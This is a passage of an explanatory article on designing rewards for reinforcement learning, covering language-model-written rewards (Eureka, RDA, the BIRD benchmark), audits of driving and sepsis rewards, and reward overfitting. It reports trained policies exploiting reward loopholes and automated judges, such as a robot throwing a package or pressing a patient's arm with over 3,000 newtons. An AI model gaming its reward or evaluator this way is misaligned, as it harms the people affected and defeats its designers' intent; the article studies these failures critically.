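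Repair can also stop too early. Suppose the agent in the three-action example had a fourth action, D, with a written reward of 4 and a true reward of 12. After the first correction the agent chooses B, and people prefer B to the reference action. The corrected reward already ranks B above the reference action, so the correction stops changing and the agent never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the comparisons contain no errors and cover every run that either policy could produce. A more exploratory version of the method has stronger guarantees, but it wasn't practical for the four benchmark tasks.

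The repaired reward had another limit in the insulin task. When the researchers used it to train a new policy for much longer than they had trained policies during the repair, the patient's results eventually got worse. They advise training the final policy for about as long as the policies used in the repair.

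## The case for letting a language model write the reward

Reward repair still needs someone to write the first reward and compare the runs. A fourth group of researchers wants to automate the tuning loop. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. A program trains a policy on each and scores the results, and the model uses the scores to write better versions.

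Advocates point out that a reward function written by a language model is readable code, unlike a neural-network reward, and that people can state what they want in ordinary language. A computer can also try far more versions than a person can. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known system of this kind, which writes 80 reward functions in one search. The researchers ran five searches for each task, for a total of 400 reward functions, whereas the experts who tuned rewards for Hungry Thirsty tried about four each.

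### One round of Eureka

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a round of a smaller version of Eureka, with eight candidates. The task, from the Meta-World set of exercises for a simulated robot arm, is to press a button.

1. The language model receives the task description and the simulator's code, without the reward that came with it, and writes eight reward functions.
2. A program checks that the code works. All eight pass.
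3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each reward for a million steps.
4. The benchmark's own test of success scores the policies. The best one succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does.
5. Eureka keeps the best reward and drops the other seven. The model sees how each term of the winner, such as "reach" and "press", changed during training, and writes a new version.

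The gap between 0% and 89% is the main argument for trying many candidates. The same model wrote all eight rewards for the same task, and a designer who asked for only one could have got any of them.

Eureka's prompt includes instructions for interpreting the feedback in the last step. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes during training, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the rest, the model should shrink it. People wrote these rules into the prompt, and a human designer might follow the same ones.

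One of Eureka's published examples shows why somebody should still read the code. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. The first version of the reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which paid the hand for staying away. The revised version pays for closeness instead, but it also subtracts a penalty for turning the object faster than 0.5:

penalty = exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

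The penalty is about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.007 at 1.5, so the hand can avoid nearly all of it by turning the object much faster. A person can spot this by reading the reward function, without training anything, but few people will read 400 reward functions.

### Eureka against human-written rewards

In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write reward code, on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with those that reinforcement learning researchers had written for the benchmarks. They reported that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to count ties as wins.

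People had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka chose its winner from hundreds of candidates using the same task score that decided the final comparison, and nobody reported how many versions the human designers had tried. The result is good evidence that a large search finds a better reward than the one that came with a benchmark, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat a person who had the same number of attempts.

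When Eureka started from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and Eureka alone on every task where the researchers tried this. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a formula.

Automated reward design has since become a field of its own. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says that automated systems typically produce far better rewards than people write by hand, and its experiments compare the automated methods with each other.

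### Judging behaviour without a score

Eureka needs a task metric that a program can compute, and the benchmarks supplied one for all 29 tasks. For tasks without one, such as driving well or racing with good sportsmanship, people or another model must judge the results.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a person watched videos of the trained policy and typed comments, which the language model used to revise the reward. When a four-legged robot was told to lie down, it did so, but its body was not the way up the user wanted. After a comment about which way the body should face, the next policy got it right. On a cube-stacking task, comments raised one version's success rate from zero to almost 100%. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, although they looked only at the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would. Even without comments, the generated rewards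 did about as well as expert rewards or better on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks.

REvolve (2025), designed for tasks such as driving, asks people to choose between pairs of videos and turns their choices into ratings like those used in chess. Its designers objected that Eureka discards every candidate reward except the winner, so REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and combines parts of different ones.

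People who judge every candidate have to watch a lot of video. In their automated system for Gran Turismo, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues gave most of this work to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. The vision-language model described the agents' driving in 15-second clips, and a language model used the descriptions to pick the better agent in each pair. One of the researchers then commented on the overall winner.

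They ran ten complete searches with each version of the system. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents:

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
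| Five agents per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

One person's comments on four agents therefore made most of the difference between a reliable system and an unreliable one. When choosing between agents, the automated judge agreed with human experts 74% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, so it depended heavily on the game's data about speeds and positions.

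The search also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to decide which five of the ten rewards to train. The coefficient predicted the better agent reliably only after about 100 comparisons, and each search collected at most 40, so this step probably did little.

The language model mostly chose the same kinds of terms as GT Sophy's designers. All 200 reward functions the researchers examined covered progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving.

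### Marking each part of the task

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the human comments. Their system, RDA, splits an instruction into smaller tasks. A vision-language model then watches the trained policy, scores each task from 0 to 1 and explains each score.

In one test, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Under one of RDA's early rewards, the robot leaned its chest on the package. The judge scored hand contact at 0.5, with the comment that the hands were barely touching. The language model then revised the reward, multiplying the pushing term by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the robot gets nothing for moving the package, whereas averaging the two would still multiply the pushing term by 0.4. Eureka,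 which received only numerical feedback, produced a reward that led the robot to throw the package.

Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test. For alignment, meaning how well the behaviour followed the instruction, they asked GPT-4.1 to rate videos:

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
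|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The alignment figures favour RDA. However, during the search GPT-5 judged whether videos followed the instruction, and afterwards another model from the same company judged nearly the same thing. If the two models make the same mistakes, a reward that exploits those mistakes would be rated highly by both. The thrown package is more convincing evidence, because anyone who watches the video can see that the robot didn't push it.

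### BIRD's comparison of the methods

Each of these teams used its own tasks, models and training budget, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark in October 2026 to fix this. Its researchers, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, implemented 14 published methods in one framework and compared six of them on 21 tasks. The tasks covered robot arms, simple moving robots, care work such as feeding a patient, and a walking or crawling humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and every method but one trained 40 policies per search.

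REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on the humanoid tasks, where RDA beat it. BIRD ran a version of REvolve that uses the benchmark score, so this result doesn't show how well human preferences work as a guide. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on and off, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward, instead of at the end
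- summarising the feedback for the language model
- using task success as the score
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

Most of the other 26 had small or uncertain effects, including several that the BIRD team had invented. One of these was feedback on each reward term. When Ma, Liang and colleagues removed that feedback from Eureka in 2023, average performance fell by 28.6%. The two tests used different tasks and very different language models, so both results may be right, but the later one suggests that the benefit doesn't carry over reliably.

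Revising the reward did help on some tasks. The team ran Eureka with 16 candidate rewards, written either all at once or over several rounds of feedback. Writing all 16 at once gave the worst results on three of ten robot-arm tasks, and the choice made no clear difference on the other seven. Further rounds didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own rewards, as measured by EPIC, and closer rewards didn't reliably score better.

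The team started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. The last one, which they called ERA-U, raised the average success rate by 0.21. They also created ERA-S, which is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of a vision-language model's scores. ERA-S and ERA-U came first and second across all 21 tasks, and kept those places when the team left out the four tasks used for development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA.

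BIRD classes ERA-U as unsupervised because ERA-U searches for a reward without using the benchmark score. However, its developers used benchmark scores to choose its settings. Someone with a new task and no score could use those settings but could not repeat the process of choosing them.

### What people thought of the policies

All these rankings rely on benchmark scores, so the BIRD team checked the scores against human judgement. Two team members rated 257 video clips on whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

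The two raters agreed well on completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and less well on naturalness, at 0.54. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings put the clips in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) These figures come from only 24 and 17 clips that both people rated. Agreement between human ratings of completion and the benchmark scores varied much more:

| Benchmark | Clips | Correlation with human ratings |
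|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving robots) | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care tasks) | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. On the care tasks, people rated the robots higher than the benchmark did, probably because the videos didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient, so the benchmark may well have been right. On the humanoid tasks, people gave much lower ratings than the benchmark did, because it rewarded upright forward movement that they didn't regard as walking.

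Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The flaw was therefore in the benchmark's human-written reward. It mattered because the automated search optimised hard for any behaviour that earned a high reward.

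Unnatural success was less common across the benchmarks as a whole. People rated 75 clips highly for completion, and 11 of those (15%) scored low on naturalness. But it can be dangerous. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Replacing the score with a vision-language model doesn't solve the problem. On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. As policies improve, the model gets worse at telling good ones from very good ones. It also rated clips that didn't show the outcome, and the team noticed only when people looked at the videos.

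This was a small check by two people who knew the study's purpose, and it included only two tasks from HumanoidBench. A few clear cases are enough to show that high scores can go with bad behaviour, but the check is too small to estimate how often this happens. BIRD also covers only robots and does not test whether another language model would change the rankings.

### What the programmer still decides

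Automation removes most of the work of writing terms and adjusting weights, but somebody still has to describe the task, and the description can be wrong. In the official benchmark descriptions that Ma, Liang and colleagues reproduced, the DoorOpenInward task is described as closing an open door. Eureka can recover from such a mistake because the score steers it towards the right behaviour, but a system that judges videos against the description lacks this protection.

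The programmer also decides what the reward can measure. Eureka's prompt limits the model to variables that the simulator already provides. If the simulator doesn't expose the force on a patient's arm, none of the 400 candidates can penalize it. The Gran Turismo researchers gave their model a list of variables and acknowledged putting effort into naming and annotating them properly.

The score matters most because it determines which reward the search keeps. Eureka's score for a running humanoid measured only distance covered. In a separate test, Ma, Liang and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments and showed 20 people the results. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments, although it ran more slowly. The original search had found a reward that did well on the score, but the score didn't measure whether the gait was safe and steady.

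One way to limit the damage is to let the model write only part of the reward. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps an organisation's existing objective and has a language model add a term for preferences that people state in words. For example, a health programme that phones patients might ask for slightly more calls to the elderly. The user doesn't have to set a trade-off weight, but the model in effect sets one, as the programmer used to, through the size of the term it adds. If it doubles the term, the preference counts for twice as much against the original objective.

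Finally, somebody decides when to stop. These systems mostly run for a fixed number of rounds, usually four or five. On RDA's package task, the robot reached 100% success by the second round but was still pushing with its chest. Its alignment rating began at 0.30 and rose to 0.68 in later rounds. A programmer who stopped as soon as the success score was perfect would have kept the chest-pushing policy.

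## How much of the designer's judgement enters a hand-set reward

With automated systems, a person still describes the task and chooses the score. A designer who sets a reward by hand also chooses every term and weight. The reward may therefore be subjective, meaning that another competent designer would have chosen differently. It may also be biased, meaning that designers' choices lean systematically away from what the people affected would accept.

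Suppose ten designers each set a crash penalty for the same car, and everyone affected agrees that it should be about 1,000. If the ten penalties range from 500 to 1,500 and average 1,000, the choice is subjective but not biased. If all ten are close to 10, the choice is biased and hardly subjective. Averaging over more designers would cancel out individual differences, but it wouldn't correct a bias they all share.

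### Where the choices enter

The designer first chooses which outcomes to include in the reward. A driving reward that rewards progress but has no term for passengers' comfort does not penalise harsh acceleration. Omitting an outcome has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, whether or not the designer considered it.

The designer then has to decide how to measure each outcome. Knox and colleagues consider an obvious measure of progress, the share of the route that the car has covered. Suppose one taxi service always drops passengers halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both score 50% on average, but Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the one that cancels. A better measure would depend on why the passenger is travelling, because a half-finished trip is worse for somebody who needs urgent medicine than for somebody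 who wants a snack, but the car is unlikely to have that information.

The designer chooses weights to trade these measures off against each other, which is difficult even within a single outcome. The penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, hours lost in court and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another.

Shaping adds the designer's beliefs about how to do the task to the reward. One reward that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Another gave a bonus for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this, so whether the term is part of the task or the designer's opinion can depend on the state.

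Somebody also decides whose interests count. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents, and they expect the right balance to vary between regions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* gives the example of a video recommender rewarded for the time people spend watching. Users' interests then count only insofar as they affect viewing time. People outside the system may not count at all, because the reward leaves out harm to them, as the AIhub article *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) points out.

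Designers can settle some of these choices with evidence. A designer who believes that lane changes cause crashes can train cars with and without a penalty for changing lanes and count the crashes. But no experiment can establish how many minutes of a passenger's time are worth a small risk to a cyclist.

### The driving audit

Knox and colleagues audited such choices in a review of 19 papers on driving, which came out in 2021 with a journal version in 2023. They included every paper on the subject that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected driving venues. They applied eight sanity checks to the papers' rewards. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

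| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for methods as well as outcomes, with no guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| 2. Order of preference | Does the reward rank two runs as people would? | 7 of 9 testable rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk | How many crashes does the reward accept? | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
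| 4. Loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour seen after training? | No catastrophic cases; one team's car kept to the middle of the track when it shouldn't have |
| 5. Missing outcomes | What has the designer left out? | No count |
| 6. Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same thing, as collisions and repair costs partly do? | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward to help the agent learn? | All 8 teams that explained their process |
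| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper state the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 papers did |

Check 2 is the earlier comparison between a car that crashes halfway and one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues assumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. The CARLA reward gives about 501 to the car that crashes, almost all of it for the 500 metres driven before the impact, and 0 to the parked car.

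One of the seven rewards that failed check 2 came from a car-racing video game, where real-world standards of safety don't apply. Without it, six of the remaining eight failed.

Knox and colleagues ignored discounting when they calculated these returns, and they assumed a one-kilometre trip for papers that didn't give a length. Different assumptions would change the numbers but probably not the rankings, since most of the gaps are very large. Discounting would often make the problem worse, because the crash comes after the reward for progress and its penalty would be discounted more. The audit's main limit is that it covers only research papers from 2017 to 2020, most of which used simulators, so it doesn't show what rewards car makers use.

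### How much risk a reward accepts

Check 3 looks for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with a crash halfway on all the others. The break-even point, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point, is where

return for parking = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

The earlier driving example gave 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. So 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long, the car completes five trips and half of another between collisions:

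(5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km per collision

A designer can change this figure without touching the crash penalty. Success is worth 10 in every row of this table:

| Crash | Parked | Trip length | Successes per crash | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 10 km | 0.5 | 10 |
| −50 | 0 | 10 km | 5 | 55 |
| −50 | −5 | 10 km | 3 | 35 |
| −50 | 0 | 1 km | 5 | 5.5 |
| −500 | 0 | 10 km | 50 | 505 |
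| −2,000 | 0 | 10 km | 200 | 2,005 |

A small penalty for running out of time while parked, apparently meant to stop the car dawdling, also lowers the standard of safety from 55 km to 35 km.

Seven of the nine audited rewards have no break-even point, because they rank even a car that crashes on every trip above a parked one. Of the other two, one was for crossing junctions. It gives 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash, which again works out at about five successes per crash. But each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the reward accepts a collision every 0.11 km. The other was for driving among pedestrians on maps 40 metres wide, and it accepts one every 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints a return of −516 for that crash, but the reward formula and the final result both imply about −2,340.)

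Knox and colleagues estimate that even the stricter of these two rewards would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 have. This implies that the drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. On 10 km trips, the crash penalty would have to be about 2,000 to set the same standard. They also assume that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37, so matching a sober teenager would require a penalty of about 75,000.

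Comparing distances is somewhat unfair because a junction is one of the riskiest parts of a drive, while the human figures include all kinds of road. But one crash in every six crossings would be unacceptable by any measure.

All nine rewards err in the same direction, which is evidence of bias, not just differing opinions. A likely cause is that a heavy crash penalty can teach a half-trained car to stay parked, as described earlier. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

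### Five teams in one simulator

Five of the nine rewards were for cars in the CARLA simulator, which makes their designers' choices easier to compare. The team that created CARLA in 2017 wrote one of these rewards, and teams led by Liang (2018), Chen (2019), Wang (2020) and Toromanoff (2020) wrote the other four. The tasks differed, but in all of them the car had to follow a route without hitting anything.

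The raw penalties aren't comparable because each team used its own scale. Dividing each penalty by the reward for a second of good driving, at the speeds that Knox and colleagues assumed, puts them on the same footing:

| Team | Penalty for hitting a car | Driving time that earns it back | Return for a crash halfway | Return for parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0.00002 | About a millionth of a second | 501 | 0 |
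| Liang | 100 | 0.17 seconds | 16,900 | 0 |
| Chen | 10 | 0.2 seconds | 601.5 | −50 |
| Wang | 50 | 6.7 seconds | 174.8 | −3,711 |
| Toromanoff | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 599 | 25 |

CARLA's figure may be a mistake about units. Even without it, the largest penalty is worth 67 times as much driving as the smallest, so the choice was highly subjective. It was also biased, since a car under any of these rewards could earn back the penalty in less than seven seconds. (A crash also ends the run and costs the car its future reward, so all five rewards do rank arriving above crashing.)

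Some of this scatter probably reflects the difficulty of expressing a goal in numbers rather than different values. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, everyone wanted the spacecraft to land, but the weights people chose without the alignment score gave very uneven results. Booth and colleagues also gave many experts a single task, Hungry Thirsty. Both studies fixed the goal in advance, so they can't measure how much designers would disagree about the goal itself. People do disagree about such things. The two BIRD raters agreed less on whether a robot moved naturally than on whether it finished the task.

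### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis treatment is a second case where many teams have written rewards for one task. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for better doses, since they can't let a half-trained system experiment on patients.

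Designers of rewards for medical treatment can reasonably disagree about what to reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that a simple reward for survival is less prone to misspecification, but makes learning less efficient and the results harder to estimate. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards improvement in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, on the grounds that this is more suitable than the final outcome alone for judging a sequence of treatments.

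Designers must use judgement even to define survival. Some researchers count deaths within 90 days, but Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, count only deaths before the patient leaves intensive care. They argue that the system should be penalised only for outcomes it can control, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge might teach it not to discharge stable patients. But a patient might reasonably care more about being alive in three months than about leaving intensive care alive.

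One formula for sepsis has become popular. At each step, the reward is

−0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and unchanged
− 0.125 × rise in SOFA score
− 2 × tanh(rise in lactate)

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. At the end, the system typically gains 15 if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies.

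*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) took these three weights from a 2017 paper by Raghu and colleagues, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses them too. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same formula with weights it attributes to clinicians. Xu and colleagues describe the choice of weights in rewards of this kind as "largely ad-hoc". Copying weights can turn one team's subjective choice into a bias across a whole field, and agreement between papers that share weights is not evidence that the weights are right.

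Under these weights, a one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. A 12-point rise in the SOFA score, half of its 0-to-24 scale, lowers it by about the same amount.

The tanh function limits the lactate penalty so that it can't outweigh the patient's survival, but it also creates a loophole. If lactate jumps by four units in one step, the penalty is about 2. If it then falls by one unit in each of the next four steps, the reward is about 1.52 each time, or 6.1 in total. Other things being equal, the total reward is therefore about 4 points higher for a patient who suddenly gets worse and slowly recovers than for one whose lactate never changes. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited the same kind of flaw. A treatment policy may never find this loophole, because doctors can't control lactate so precisely, but few doctors would rank the first patient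 above the second.

### What changes when the sepsis reward changes

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used records from 25,370 intensive care stays to train policies with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the reward. One reward counted only survival, another used SOFA and lactate, a third used a warning score based on vital signs, and the fourth was learned from doctors' discharge summaries.

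For each patient, they measured how far the doctors' doses were from a policy's recommendations, then checked how this difference related to the patient's outcome. The survival reward, the SOFA-and-lactate reward and the learned reward gave nearly the same result on deaths, but the outcome-based rewards were associated with more aggressive use of fluids and drugs. The pattern was similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

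A reward for survival alone doesn't penalise treatment, so one would expect it to favour heavier treatment. Xu and colleagues also report that policies trained on existing hand-made rewards tended to give higher doses than policies trained on their own reward, which does penalise treatment. But the two studies share an author, each favours its own reward, and neither tested its policies on patients. Tan and colleagues report associations, which don't show that following a policy would improve outcomes.

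An older comparison, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023), gives an idea of how much can depend on the reward. It built seven rewards from three sets of clinical criteria, used separately and in combination. Mortality under the resulting policies, estimated from past records rather than observed, ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the doctors. The set of criteria that did worst alone was part of the best combination, which would have been hard to predict from the rewards themselves. A team that had tried only one reward could have concluded that its system was clearly better than doctors or clearly worse.

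Doctors seem to agree more when they judge whole cases. Tan and colleagues asked three clinicians to score 150 discharge summaries from 1 to 5 for how well the patient's illness had gone. Their weighted kappa was 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scale made agreement easier, because it reserved 1 and 2 for patients who died and 3 to 5 for survivors. But the result suggests that much of the variation among sepsis rewards arises when researchers turn a shared judgement into a formula.

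### Opening the choices to challenge

Defenders of hand-set rewards can reply that somebody has to make these judgements, and that people can at least challenge a written number. The reward in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* is a good example. It subtracts 10 when the system breaks the treatment guidelines. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of survival under the guidelines, so that following them has an expected reward of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 15 = 0, leaving aside the rewards for individual steps. If q is the chance of survival when the system breaks them, breaking them is worthwhile only when

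15q − 15(1 − q) − 10 > 0

so q must be above 83%. (The reward also has a cap, which lowers this to 80%.) Some doctors would find that too timid, and others would think it sensible for a system that has never treated anyone. Either way, they have a specific number to argue about.

This reply is persuasive, but it holds only if people can find the number, work out what it means and get somebody to change it. Nine of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely didn't publish enough for outsiders to do the calculation.

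One proposal for fixing this is the Reward Report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* recommends that designers record which performance measures they considered, what feedback the system uses, why they thought the reward and the rest of the set-up were appropriate, and when they will revise the report in light of how the system behaves in use. Reward Reports build on "model cards" and "datasheets", which document trained models and their data. The paper argues that many of the risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so designers need to address them before training. It also argues that choosing a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy". The paper is written for regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups. Outsiders could audit a Reward Report, and people could use it to contest a design in court.

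A report on a driving reward could include the break-even figure. Someone who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can object to a collision every 55 km, but probably not to a weight of −50. Because the designers write the report, it may omit whatever they overlooked in the reward. Researchers also get little credit for the time they spend writing one. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that the field should benchmark and publish reward design as a research contribution in its own right.

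Designers can also report how much their conclusions depend on the sizes of the rewards. *Can one-step reinforcement learning guide optimal timing for PEG and tracheostomy* studies when to give patients with severe brain injuries feeding and breathing tubes, using reward sizes that experts set by rule of thumb. The researchers first multiplied all the rewards by the same number, but this can't change which timing comes out best. They then varied one reward at a time, a much more useful test because it can show that a conclusion depends on a single guess.

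Involving other people can expose choices that a designer wouldn't think to question. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) brings doctors into the design process by looking for cases where a learned policy recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment. *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020) looks for a set of acceptable rewards instead of one. A reward is acceptable if its policies don't perform too differently from past practice and existing data are sufficient to evaluate them with confidence. The set shows how much choice the designer still has, but the method also favours whatever doctors already do, including any bias.

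Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can add outcomes together without inventing weights. Governments already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 to everyone involved, it would take more than a million trips to offset each fatal crash on this scale, a far stricter standard than any in the audit. The designer would be using a figure that people outside the project have already debated. For outcomes without an official figure, Knox and colleagues propose asking what people would pay. But richer people can pay more to avoid the same harm, so their preferences would count for more unless the designer corrected for income.

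## Does trial and error produce the reward the designer meant

Arguing over a published weight is useful only if the weight expresses what its designer wanted. Most designers choose weights by trial and error, and Booth and colleagues used the Hungry Thirsty task to test how well this works. They looked for rewards that work only with the learning algorithm used to tune them, and for rewards that describe the wrong task, so that even a perfect learner would behave badly.

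### Rewards that suit only one learner

In machine learning, a model is overfit when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Booth and colleagues extend the idea to rewards. Here the designer tunes the reward in one set-up, meaning an algorithm, its settings and a version of the task, and the danger is that it does badly in others. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set-up D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

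average score of r₁ in D₁ > average score of r₂ in D₁

average score of r₁ across D < average score of r₂ across D

D is the wider range of set-ups in which somebody might use the reward. The score is the task metric.

Their results include a pair of rewards that fits this definition. One is the reward, described earlier, that does well at a discount factor of 0.99 but badly at 0.5. The table gives the average number of steps without hunger for a Q-learning system, out of 400,000:

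| Discount factor | [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.8 | 82,000 | 107,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 101,000 |
| Average | 64,000 | 102,000 |

The gap at 0.99 is too small to be meaningful, so a designer who tuned only at that value could easily have picked the reward on the left.

The reward on the right is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and reduced by 0.05, which gives [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Every run lasts 200 steps, so this change rescales and shifts all returns in the same way and keeps the policies in the same order. The reward gives no credit for drinking. It differs from the metric mainly in that it penalises hungry steps, which Singh and colleagues suspected their learner needed.

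Even this reward doesn't do well at every learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each new experience moves the system's estimates. When Booth and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.25, the reward's score fell to about 54,000, while another reward reached 77,000.

### How often the ranking changes

To see how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues trained ten systems with each of 5,196 rewards in several set-ups. They ranked the rewards by average score in each set-up and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, the statistic the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based on.

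They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Training these takes minutes rather than seconds, so they tested only 107 rewards. Participants in their human study had written all 107, and each was correct for at least the easy layouts of the task.

| Set-ups compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Chance that the better of two rewards stays better |
|---|---|---|---|
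| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
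| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

The last column follows from the correlation if there are no ties. A designer who finds the better of two rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 has learned almost nothing about which is better at 0.5.

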